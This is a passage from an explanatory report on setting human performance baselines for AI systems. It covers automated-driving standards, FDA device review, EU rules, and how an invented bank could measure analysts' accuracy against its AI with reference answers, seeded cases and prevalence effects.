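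The workshops also suggest that other kinds of evidence may reassure people more than a human comparison does. When asked which single kind they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition of "careful and competent driver" that could make the standard easier to check. For systems that keep a car in its lane, it would mean someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners at the CBR, the Dutch body that runs driving tests. Researchers could then recruit people who meet the entry requirement and record how they drive. One workshop participant suggested using the British advanced driving test in a similar way. Either measure would identify competent drivers better than careful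 ones, since people may drive quite differently during a test than when they are late for work.

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The technology trade body techUK also supports it in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asks for more guidance and for assessors to judge behaviour proportionately and in context. The law firm Stewarts wants firmer wording, as Clinch and Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*. The firm thinks a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express.

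By mid-October 2026 the department was still analysing the responses, according to techUK. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and a further consultation on the wider rules is due around the turn of the year. The Act's two aims are already law, but the choice of "equivalent" over "higher" and the ten principles could still change. The government hopes to have the whole framework working in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

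### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum that writes common vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The forum held two votes because countries belong to two agreements, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such rule. UN News at first reported that the regulations would take effect in about a month, but a UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, close to the British government's estimate of early 2027.

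Both votes adopted the same rules, which require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", wording that the British consultation quotes from the draft. Some summaries, including Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), mention only a "competent" driver. Omitting "careful" matters because many competent drivers don't take care every day.

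The global rules for autonomous vehicles set no fixed performance figures, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system, present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the vehicle in use. Minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* confirm that the rules rely more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests.

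The manufacturer must also work out what a competent and careful driver would do. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the phrase is a general concept, and manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determined and applied it, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver, assess behaviours as Britain plans to, or combine the two, with no presumption that either method is better. The forum is due to discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

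A reference driver can be a set of numbers that stands in for a person. Suppose a manufacturer's reference driver takes 1.6 seconds to react, a figure that British respondents attributed to the courts, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a value chosen here for illustration. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), the car travels 21 metres before the brakes come on and another 13 metres before it stops, about 34 metres in all. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time, so an automated vehicle that hit her would fall below the standard. If she steps out 25 metres ahead, the reference driver hits her, so a collision would not count against the automated vehicle.

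However, a machine that reacted in half a second would need only about 20 metres to stop and could have avoided hitting the pedestrian at 25 metres. This example best supports the respondents who call a human standard unambitious, because such a standard can excuse crashes that the technology could prevent. How strict the standard is also depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the reference driver. Shortening the driver's reaction time to one second would cut the stopping distance to about 26 metres, making the standard stricter without changing its wording.

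The manufacturer therefore proposes the baseline, and the authority that approves the vehicle has to decide whether it is good enough. This arrangement is sensible if the authority has the staff to challenge the manufacturer's assumptions. Otherwise, two companies could claim to match a competent and careful driver while using very different drivers as their baselines.

### Medical devices: comparison by trial

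The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no equivalent of the careful and competent driver. Most devices that need its review reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The baseline is therefore an older device. A hospital can't assume that cleared radiology software matches its radiologists, because any comparison with people may have been made for a device several clearances earlier.

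For software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, the FDA has often expected a reader study. A group of doctors reads the same images with the software and without it, usually with several weeks between readings so that they don't remember the cases. The researchers score both readings against reference answers and calculate how much the doctors' performance changed. Their statistical analysis accounts for how much the results might vary with different doctors and patients.

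In a study of this kind, the human baseline is a number, the measured performance of practitioners working unaided. It describes only the doctors who took part and the images they saw, and disease is usually far more common in those images than in a clinic. The study also measures how doctors perform with the software, which isn't enough for a hospital that wants the software to work alone.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no doctor needs to interpret. In its trial, the system met fixed limits of a miss rate below 15% and a false alarm rate below 17.5%, measured against reference answers from a specialist reading centre. It did not have to be shown to be as good as an ophthalmologist. That was defensible because IDx-DR is used in ordinary doctors' surgeries, and many people with diabetes don't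 get the regular eye examination they need, so the alternative may be no examination at all.

### Human involvement without a performance level

For the uses it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act instead requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under Article 15, the provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

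Neither article sets a human benchmark. A provider could satisfy Article 15 with a system that makes more mistakes than the people it replaces, if it could justify that accuracy as appropriate to the purpose. A provider whose system outperforms people still has to design it for human oversight. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The list does not include a bank's review of money-laundering alerts, so these duties probably would not apply to the invented bank's system.

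A separate EU regulation on money laundering will matter more to the bank. From 10 July 2027, it will allow banks to use automated decisions, including those made by AI systems, under certain conditions. A decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on one, must involve "meaningful human intervention" that ensures the decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where the bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities.

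The regulation doesn't say how accurate the person has to be, either as a miss rate or as a false alarm rate. Suppose an analyst at the invented bank has three minutes to review each refusal that the AI recommends, and she agrees with all but one in a thousand. The bank could count her review as human intervention, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that it was meaningful, and the regulation wouldn't settle the disagreement. The bank would have to measure whether her involvement improves the decisions at all.

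American banks have even less guidance on the newest systems. US supervisors have long expected banks to test their models independently. Under the 2011 guidance, this included comparing a model's output with real outcomes and with other models. But the model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that write text or carry out tasks by themselves. A US bank that wanted an AI agent to investigate alerts, as Starling's does in Britain, would still have to meet its anti-money-laundering duties but would have to choose the human baseline itself.

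The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that remove or restrict content with automated tools to publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by language. This is more than most regulators require, but the Act doesn't require the same figures for human moderators. If a platform reports that its tool is wrong in 6% of removals, a reader can't tell whether people would have been wrong in 3% or 12%. The language breakdown is still useful, since it could show that a tool works well in English but badly in Maltese.

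### Choosing between the approaches

| Rules | What they require | Human performance level |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act and draft statement | Driving equivalent to a careful and competent person, checked through behaviours | Named in words |
| UN rules on automated driving | The same level, with the manufacturer explaining how it applied the concept | Named in words |
| FDA reader study | Doctors tested with and without the software | Measured in the study |
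| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Fixed limits on misses and false alarms | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Appropriate accuracy and effective human oversight | None |
| EU money-laundering regulation | Meaningful human intervention in certain customer decisions | None |
| Digital Services Act | Published error rates for automated moderation | None |

Unlike the other approaches, a named standard gives the regulator grounds to refuse a system that only matches a poor status quo. The driving case also shows a drawback. Four years after the Law Commissions reported, Britain has a phrase for the standard and ten draft principles, but no crash rate for the drivers the phrase describes.

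A trial against practitioners gives a figure for human performance, but it can set the bar too low if those practitioners are tired, rushed or poorly chosen. A duty to involve a person is the easiest standard to write into law. It is also the least informative about performance, because an organisation can comply with a reviewer who misses half of what they should catch. The duty does make someone responsible for the decision, which a low error rate doesn't do.

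A firm can also combine these approaches. The invented bank will need a person in some of its customer decisions if it operates in the EU after July 2027, and it can test its analysts in a trial as a hospital would test its doctors. For alerts where matching the present service isn't enough, it could borrow the Dutch idea and define a careful and competent analyst as someone good enough to train as an examiner of other analysts. It would then use the British draft's approach and measure human performance with analysts who are rested, undistracted and following the procedure, on the same kinds of alert that the AI will handle.

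## Deciding what counts as a correct decision

So far, the example has assumed that the bank knows which alerts were really suspicious. In practice, the easiest reference answers to use are analysts' past decisions, because the bank already has thousands of them. But they are a poor choice, since every mistake the analysts made would be counted as correct.

### What happens when past decisions are the answer key

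Scoring an AI against analysts' past decisions rewards it for agreeing with them, whether or not they were right. Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, judge the same 1,000 alerts without seeing each other's decisions.

| | Ben flags | Ben clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Anna clears | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 88% of the alerts, which sounds good. But each of them flags only one alert in ten, so they would agree most of the time even if they flagged alerts at random. By chance, both would flag 1% of the alerts (0.1 × 0.1) and both would clear 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

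kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends on how often reviewers flag cases. If Anna and Ben had each flagged half the alerts and still agreed on 88%, kappa would be 0.76. A report that gives kappa should also give the four counts used to calculate it.

Suppose the bank treats Anna's decisions as correct. Ben catches only 40 of the 100 alerts she flagged, a miss rate of 60%. If the bank treats Ben's decisions as correct instead, Anna's miss rate is also 60%. The bank can't tell from either result who is the better reviewer.

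A perfect AI would also score badly against Anna's decisions. Suppose 70 of the alerts are really suspicious: the 40 that both reviewers flagged, 15 that only Anna flagged and 15 that only Ben flagged. An AI that flagged exactly those 70 would match 55 of Anna's 100 flags, so the bank would record a miss rate of 45%. A program that copied Anna would get a perfect score, although it would miss 15 suspicious alerts and flag 45 harmless ones.

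Past decisions can also be discriminatory. In New York City, judges release white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of that gap to racial discrimination. An AI that matched those judges perfectly would reproduce the discrimination.

### How much people disagree

Noise is unwanted variation in how different people, or the same person at different times, judge the same case. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of judges, who should all impose the same sentence in the same case.

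The best-known measurement of disagreement between experts comes from an insurance company and appears in *Noise*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Two of the three ran an audit in which the company's underwriters, who set premiums, independently priced the same customers. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by a median of 43% on identical claims. When the three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

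Sentencing is noisy too. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

An audit like this gives a minimum error rate without needing reference answers. If each alert has one right answer, at least one of Anna and Ben is wrong on each of the 120 alerts they disagree about. Together they therefore make at least 120 errors, which averages to at least 6% of alerts each. Their real error rate could be much higher, because the audit can't detect alerts on which both give the same wrong answer.

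Courts rarely give the same case to two judges, so researchers have to compare how judges treat similar groups of cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did this for US asylum decisions, as does *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on about half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges at 336 hearing locations. It proposes checking how well the outcome can be predicted before the judge hears the case. If the prediction is very accurate, the facts that emerge at the hearing can't make much difference. This kind of evidence is weaker than the insurance audit because some judges may get stronger cases.

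Evidence on compliance analysts is harder to find. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests whether AI can do the work of first-line analysts, who check whether a customer is the sanctioned person with a similar name. Huyut knew of no earlier study that used public data to score this work against a written policy and measured both false positives and false negatives. Huyut's study compares AI models with simple rules, not with human analysts, so a bank that wants to know how inconsistent its own analysts are will have to audit them.

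### Outcomes that nobody sees

Past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem researchers call selective labels. This makes outcomes harder to use as reference answers, even though they seem better for that purpose than people's decisions.

Bail is the standard example. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether he would come back only if the judge releases him. The judge has to assess every defendant, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the known outcomes only estimates how defendants behave when a judge has already thought them safe enough to release.

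The same problem arises wherever an organisation screens people in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In child welfare, for example, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that outcomes such as placement in foster care are known only for families that officials chose to investigate.

The bank's records have a similar gap, because it investigates the alerts that analysts flag and learns little about the ones they close. In the first example, the existing process flagged 556 alerts, 164 of them suspicious, and closed the other 9,444. Of the closed alerts, 36 were suspicious, but the bank's records show all 9,444 as harmless. Suppose that of the 170 suspicious alerts the AI caught, the existing process also caught 150 and closed the other 20.

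| | Miss rate in the bank's records | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 0% | 18% |
| AI system | 8.5% | 15% |

The process appears never to miss anything, because the records count an alert as suspicious only if the process flagged it. The AI is better but appears worse, because the records count its 20 extra catches as false alarms.

### How researchers compared an algorithm with judges

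In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made part of this comparison without guessing the missing outcomes. Their 2017 working paper describes 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict this from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

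The method relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Imagine a lenient judge who releases 90 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 miss court. The researchers start with the 90 people the lenient judge released and count the ten whom the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. If five of those ten missed court, then nine of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the 80 the stricter judge released. The researchers know whether each of the 90 missed court because the lenient judge released them all.

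In the real data, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher and 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had picked the same number of extra people to jail, in order of predicted risk, it would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate by only 2.8 points.

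This result rests on two main assumptions. First, lenient and strict judges must see similar defendants, which is plausible because the judge on duty hears whatever cases come in that day. Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that defendants' recorded characteristics varied with the judge's leniency. Second, lenient judges must not be unusually good at spotting warning signs that the records leave out, or the algorithm would get credit for their skill. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on people whom lenient judges had released, then used it to predict how people released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have had this skill.

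The study's headline figures need a stronger assumption. The researchers estimate that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. This would mean releasing some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption would be too favourable if judges had jailed people because of something the records don't include, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers therefore also tried an extreme assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains shrank but remained large, at about 14% fewer missed court dates or about 19% fewer people in jail.

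The judges might also have had aims that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violence, although New York law didn't require them to consider it. But basing decisions on defendants' risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15%, so this concern doesn't explain the result. The figures also assume that judges would follow the algorithm every time, which they surely wouldn't.

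Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes a more cautious approach by testing judges one at a time. In a 2022 draft, he argues that the earlier study pools all judges and so has to assume that they share the same priorities, apply them to every kind of defendant and have equally good private information. His test uses other judges' decisions to calculate the highest rate at which the people a judge jailed could have missed court if released. If some group she released missed court more often than that, neither private information nor priorities that depend only on a few characteristics Rambachan specifies, such as race and age, could justify her choices.

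At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges failed this test. According to the draft, replacing their decisions with an algorithm's for defendants with the highest or lowest predicted risk did no harm and could do considerable good. Replacing judges altogether had mixed effects. Depending on how society weighs jailing people against missed court dates, the worst-case result could be up to 25% worse than the judges' own decisions.

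Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, add that the finding depends on correctly specifying which characteristics judges care about. They also note that New York changed its bail system substantially in 2019, after the period the data cover.

The difficulty remains whenever people see more than the records contain. Researchers usually assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, and their forecasts can be wrong if one did (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2018). The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only partial answers when judges have extra information, and it needs a similar assumption to give exact ones. The bail evidence is therefore strong that many judges ranked defendants badly, but much weaker on how many crimes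 an algorithm would prevent or how many jail places it would save.

The bank could use the same method in reverse if it assigns alerts to analysts at random. It would take the alerts flagged by the analysts who flag most, all of which somebody investigated, and have the AI drop the least suspicious until only as many remained as a less strict analyst had flagged. It could then count how many real cases the AI and that analyst had each caught.

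The bail study also shows what is wrong with scoring an AI by its agreement with people. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges achieved. When judges departed from their usual patterns, perhaps because of their mood or the defendant's appearance, their decisions tended to be worse. Scoring the model against the judges' actual decisions would have counted its improvements as errors.

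### Building better reference answers

A bank can build reference answers from later outcomes, a panel of experts, seeded cases or a written rule.

Later outcomes are the closest to what the bank cares about, but they arrive slowly and are often only stand-ins for the truth. Rearrest, for example, depends partly on where the police patrol. Bad luck can also make a sensible decision look wrong. The main problem is selective labels, which the bank can address by investigating some closed alerts. This is expensive if it picks them at random. With 36 suspicious alerts among 9,444, it would have to investigate about 5,200 to find 20 suspicious ones.

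Investigating only the closed alerts that the AI would have flagged would take much less work. If there were 410 of these, the bank would find all 20 of the suspicious alerts that the AI caught and the existing process missed. That is enough to tell which of the two catches more, because a suspicious alert that both cleared is a miss for both. The bank would still need a random sample to estimate the true miss rate of either, because this method doesn't find the 16 suspicious alerts that both cleared.

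Some researchers guess the missing outcomes instead. They assume that a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject similar cases, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes. A bank could likewise assume that an alert is harmless if nearly every analyst would close it. This costs almost nothing, but the bank would label as harmless any scheme that fools all the analysts.

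A panel can judge any alert, including closed ones. If three specialists each get 90% of alerts right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Specialists from one bank have usually had the same training, though, so they may make the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain. They also have only the customer's file, so their answer is what a careful expert would conclude from it, which may not be what the customer was really doing. That answer is arguably a fairer standard for a reviewer, who has the same file.

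If each specialist spent 20 minutes on each alert, three specialists would need 10,000 hours to judge all 10,000 alerts in the bank's baseline statement, or about six years of one person's working time. Two specialists could instead read every alert and call in the third only when they disagreed. The majority decision would always be the same, and the work would take about 7,100 hours if the two disagreed on 12% of alerts, as Anna and Ben did. Under the baseline statement, the specialists already don't see the AI's decisions. They should also decide separately before they talk, or one confident colleague may sway the rest.

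A bank knows the answers to seeded cases because it invented them, so it can also use them to test staff. They take little work to reuse once written. However, they cover only the tricks their writers thought of, and mistakes in writing them can be serious. Huyut invented 1,200 customers based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists, and 11,000 who weren't on them. Three AI models and a simple rule then decided which name matches to pass on to an investigator, following a 291-word policy. The policy told them to tolerate small differences in dates of birth but to clear a customer whose date clearly conflicted with the list.

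The models passed a test that allowed them to miss at most 2 percentage points more sanctioned people than the rule. Huyut then looked into why the rule had missed anyone, since it applied the date policy exactly. A fault in the program that generated the fictional customers had given 21 of the sanctioned people dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule had correctly cleared them, but this counted as a mistake under the answer key. Without those 21, who were fewer than 2% of the sanctioned customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6–2.2%, and none of the models passed.

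A written rule applied mechanically is the cheapest of the four and gives the same answer every time. It suits questions such as whether two dates conflict, but not ones that need judgement. Huyut's rule didn't distinguish a different surname from another spelling of the same one, so it sent 298 innocent customers to an investigator, while the most selective model sent seven. If the rule had been the answer key, at least 291 of that model's correct decisions would have counted as misses. Even a rule that works perfectly measures only whether reviewers follow the policy, which may overlook some kinds of laundering.

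The bank will probably need all of these. It could use a rule for dates and missing documents, a panel for most other alerts, later investigations to check the panel, and a few seeded cases for schemes too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

### When competent people reasonably disagree

Some alerts have no single right answer. Two good analysts may read the same file and disagree about whether a shopkeeper's explanation for a large cash deposit is plausible.

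*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a single answer can fit such questions. The researchers gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly on social and moral judgement, each with one official answer. On average, people chose that answer 69.7% of the time. When asked whether a remark was supportive, they chose it 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The participants were online recruits, not specialists, so these figures are weak evidence about compliance. But the researchers' advice still applies to compliance. They recommend keeping the full spread of human answers, rather than a single answer, where no objective standard exists.

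The bank should first find out why its specialists disagree. If they read the policy differently, the bank should rewrite the policy and ask them again. If the file lacks a crucial fact, the correct decision may be to ask the customer for it, and the test should allow that answer.

If the specialists still disagree, the bank should record how they voted. Suppose five specialists judge 1,000 alerts and split three to two on 40 of them. The bank can accept either decision on those 40 and calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate on the rest. It should still count how many of the 40 the AI flags. If the average specialist flags 20 and the AI flags none, none of the AI's decisions on those alerts counts as wrong, but the AI is clearly more lenient than the specialists. The manager in charge then has to decide whether to accept that or send such alerts to a person.

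Accepting either answer can also make the test too easy, since a careless specialist creates disagreements where there should be none. The bank should ask specialists for written reasons and accept either answer on an alert only if at least two specialists support each one.

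## Measuring how well people do the job

Once the bank has reference answers, it can work out how often its analysts are wrong. This error rate will describe their ordinary work only if the decisions come from that work, and a special test often doesn't reproduce it.

### How the bank could do it

The bank's baseline statement already solves part of the problem, because it covers 10,000 alerts that analysts decided with their usual workload, tools, deadlines and mix of cases, before anyone planned to score them.

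These decisions show how well the whole process works, but very little about individual analysts. About 200 of the alerts are suspicious, or five for each of the 40 analysts. If all the analysts were equally skilled and missed 25% of suspicious alerts, nine or ten of them would still catch all five by chance, and about four would miss three or more. The bank could mistake these chance differences for differences in skill.

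Seeded cases give each analyst more suspicious alerts to decide. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital's breast screening service. They spread them over nine months so that cancer did not become noticeably more common. The bank could write 40 suspicious cases for each analyst. At 30 alerts a day, an analyst sees about 7,200 a year, 144 of them suspicious, so adding 40 over the year would raise the share of suspicious alerts from 2% to about 2.5%. Adding all 40 in one month would raise that month's share to about 8%, and the analyst would probably notice.

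The cases can be invented or come from the bank's own past. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend seeding to test the people who supervise AI agents. For a historical case, they suggest that someone first work out the answer with enough time and resources. The organisation can then compare that careful review with what reviewers catch under their normal workload, to see how much the workload reduces what they catch. The method would work equally well for alerts.

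Someone has to intercept the seeded cases that analysts flag, or the bank will report invented customers to the authorities. The cases need to look like the rest of the queue, and analysts who sit together should get different versions of the same scheme. The bank should not reveal the answers until the measurement is over.

The bank needs to sample people as well as cases. Suppose its 40 analysts miss 25% of suspicious cases on average, and their individual miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the bank tests five randomly chosen analysts on 40 suspicious cases each, its estimate of the average will typically be about 5 points off. If it spreads the same 200 decisions across all 40 analysts, the typical error is about 3 points. Even if the five analysts judged unlimited cases, the typical error would be about 4 points, because those five may not resemble the other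 35. Using volunteers would be worse still, since they may be unusually good or keen.

The bank should report each person's miss rate and false alarm rate (without names), not only the averages. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of psychology experiments for AI agents, shows one way to use the spread. It subtracts the human average from the AI's result, divides by the human standard deviation and converts the answer to a percentile on the bell curve. The bank's AI misses 15%, which is one standard deviation better than the average analyst, so it would beat about 84% of them. That leaves about six analysts who miss fewer suspicious alerts than the AI. The bank would want to identify them before reassigning anyone, although 40 cases per person are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 40% but not 20% from 30%.

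### When people know about the test

People often work more carefully when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues measured this in a Canadian hospital in 2014, using electronic counters on the hand-wash dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, so an auditor's observations would have overstated how often staff normally cleaned their hands. A compliance test has the same weakness if analysts know which alerts are part of the test.

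A test can also understate how well people do their jobs. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) found that radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than they read the same kind of images in a research session, possibly because no patient is waiting for the answer in a research session. A bank therefore can't assume that an announced test will overstate how well its staff perform, so it can't correct the result by subtracting a few points.

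Blind seeding avoids both errors, but staff should know that it happens, though not when. Knowing this may make them a little more careful all year. If the seeding is permanent, that extra care is part of the existing process and belongs in the baseline. If the bank stops seeding after the measurement, the baseline will probably slightly overstate how well staff normally do the job.

### When the cases people look for are rare

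People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in jumbled, semi-transparent pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The same thing seems to happen to professionals. In the hospital study, radiologists missed 30% of the seeded cancers during normal screening. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. They were also no longer doing ordinary clinical work, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose these cases for the study, so 30% is not the hospital's overall miss rate (Scientific American, *Why We Don't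 See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*).

A miss rate can rise because people become worse at telling the cases apart or because they become more reluctant to flag anything. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means a person is better at telling suspicious cases from harmless ones, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to flag.

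*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches for a target when it was rare (mostly 2–5% of cases) and when it was present about half the time. People were much more reluctant to flag cases when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell cases apart did not reliably change. The true increase in reluctance is probably smaller, because the small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

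For the invented bank, the effect could distort the comparison between its reviewers and the AI. The average reviewer catches 75% of suspicious alerts and flags 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.96 and a c of about 0.30. Suppose the bank tests her on a set in which half the alerts are suspicious, and she keeps the same ability but loses her reluctance to flag alerts, so c falls to 0. Her miss rate falls from 25% to 16%, and her false alarm rate rises from 10% to 16%. The AI's threshold stays where the bank set it, so it still misses 15% and flags 5%. On this test, she and the AI would miss about the same share of suspicious alerts, although the AI misses far fewer in real work. The test would also exaggerate the AI's advantage on false alarms.

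It is less certain that compliance analysts behave this way. Nearly all the evidence comes from people searching pictures, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, reluctance rose more when people learned after each decision whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback, and some became readier to put items in one category as it became rarer. An analyst reviewing alerts sorts files into suspicious and harmless and seldom learns whether a closed alert was really harmless, so she might flag more files as real cases become rarer. Because the bank can't predict which way its analysts' judgments will shift, it has a strong reason to measure them at the real prevalence.

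Some kinds of case are also rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one alert in 50 is suspicious but only one in 10,000 concerns terrorist financing, analysts could have a low overall miss rate and still miss most of the terrorist financing cases. The seeded cases should include the rarest types, and the bank should report the results for those types separately.

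Seeding test cases into people's work can measure how often they miss rare targets, but it probably won't reduce those misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried several remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

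### Missing tools, tiny samples and people who use AI

Microsoft's diagnostic system beat doctors who lacked their normal tools by about 66 percentage points, and nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the missing tools. A better design would have used unpublished cases, given a random half of the doctors their usual tools, and reported both groups' averages, so that the difference showed how much the tools helped. The bank's test could have the same problem. An analyst who can't search the web may be unable to check whether a customer's supplier exists, and her miss rate would then be a poor measure of her judgement.

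A baseline can also rest on very few people. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build AI agents for business tasks, such as finding policy violations in a document meant for customers. For comparison, two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. On the policy task, the agents they built scored 0.43 and 0.66, and the AI's agents averaged 0.35. On a task that involved turning recorded customer calls into structured notes, the people scored 0.45 and 0.74 and the AI scored 0.64, so the AI would have beaten a baseline based on only the first person and lost to one based on only the second.

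Two scores give almost no information about how well people in general do the job. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean, calculated from scores of 0.43 and 0.66, is wider than the whole 0-to-1 scale. Srivastava and colleagues do publish both scores, which lets readers see the problem, and describe each attempt as a comparison point rather than a model solution.

The people in that study could also use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The AI results came from the same model working alone. The comparison therefore shows what a skilled person adds to Opus 4.8, which is useful to a company that already gives its staff the assistant. It doesn't show whether the model does better than people working without AI. The AI's average also covers only successful attempts, which favours the AI.

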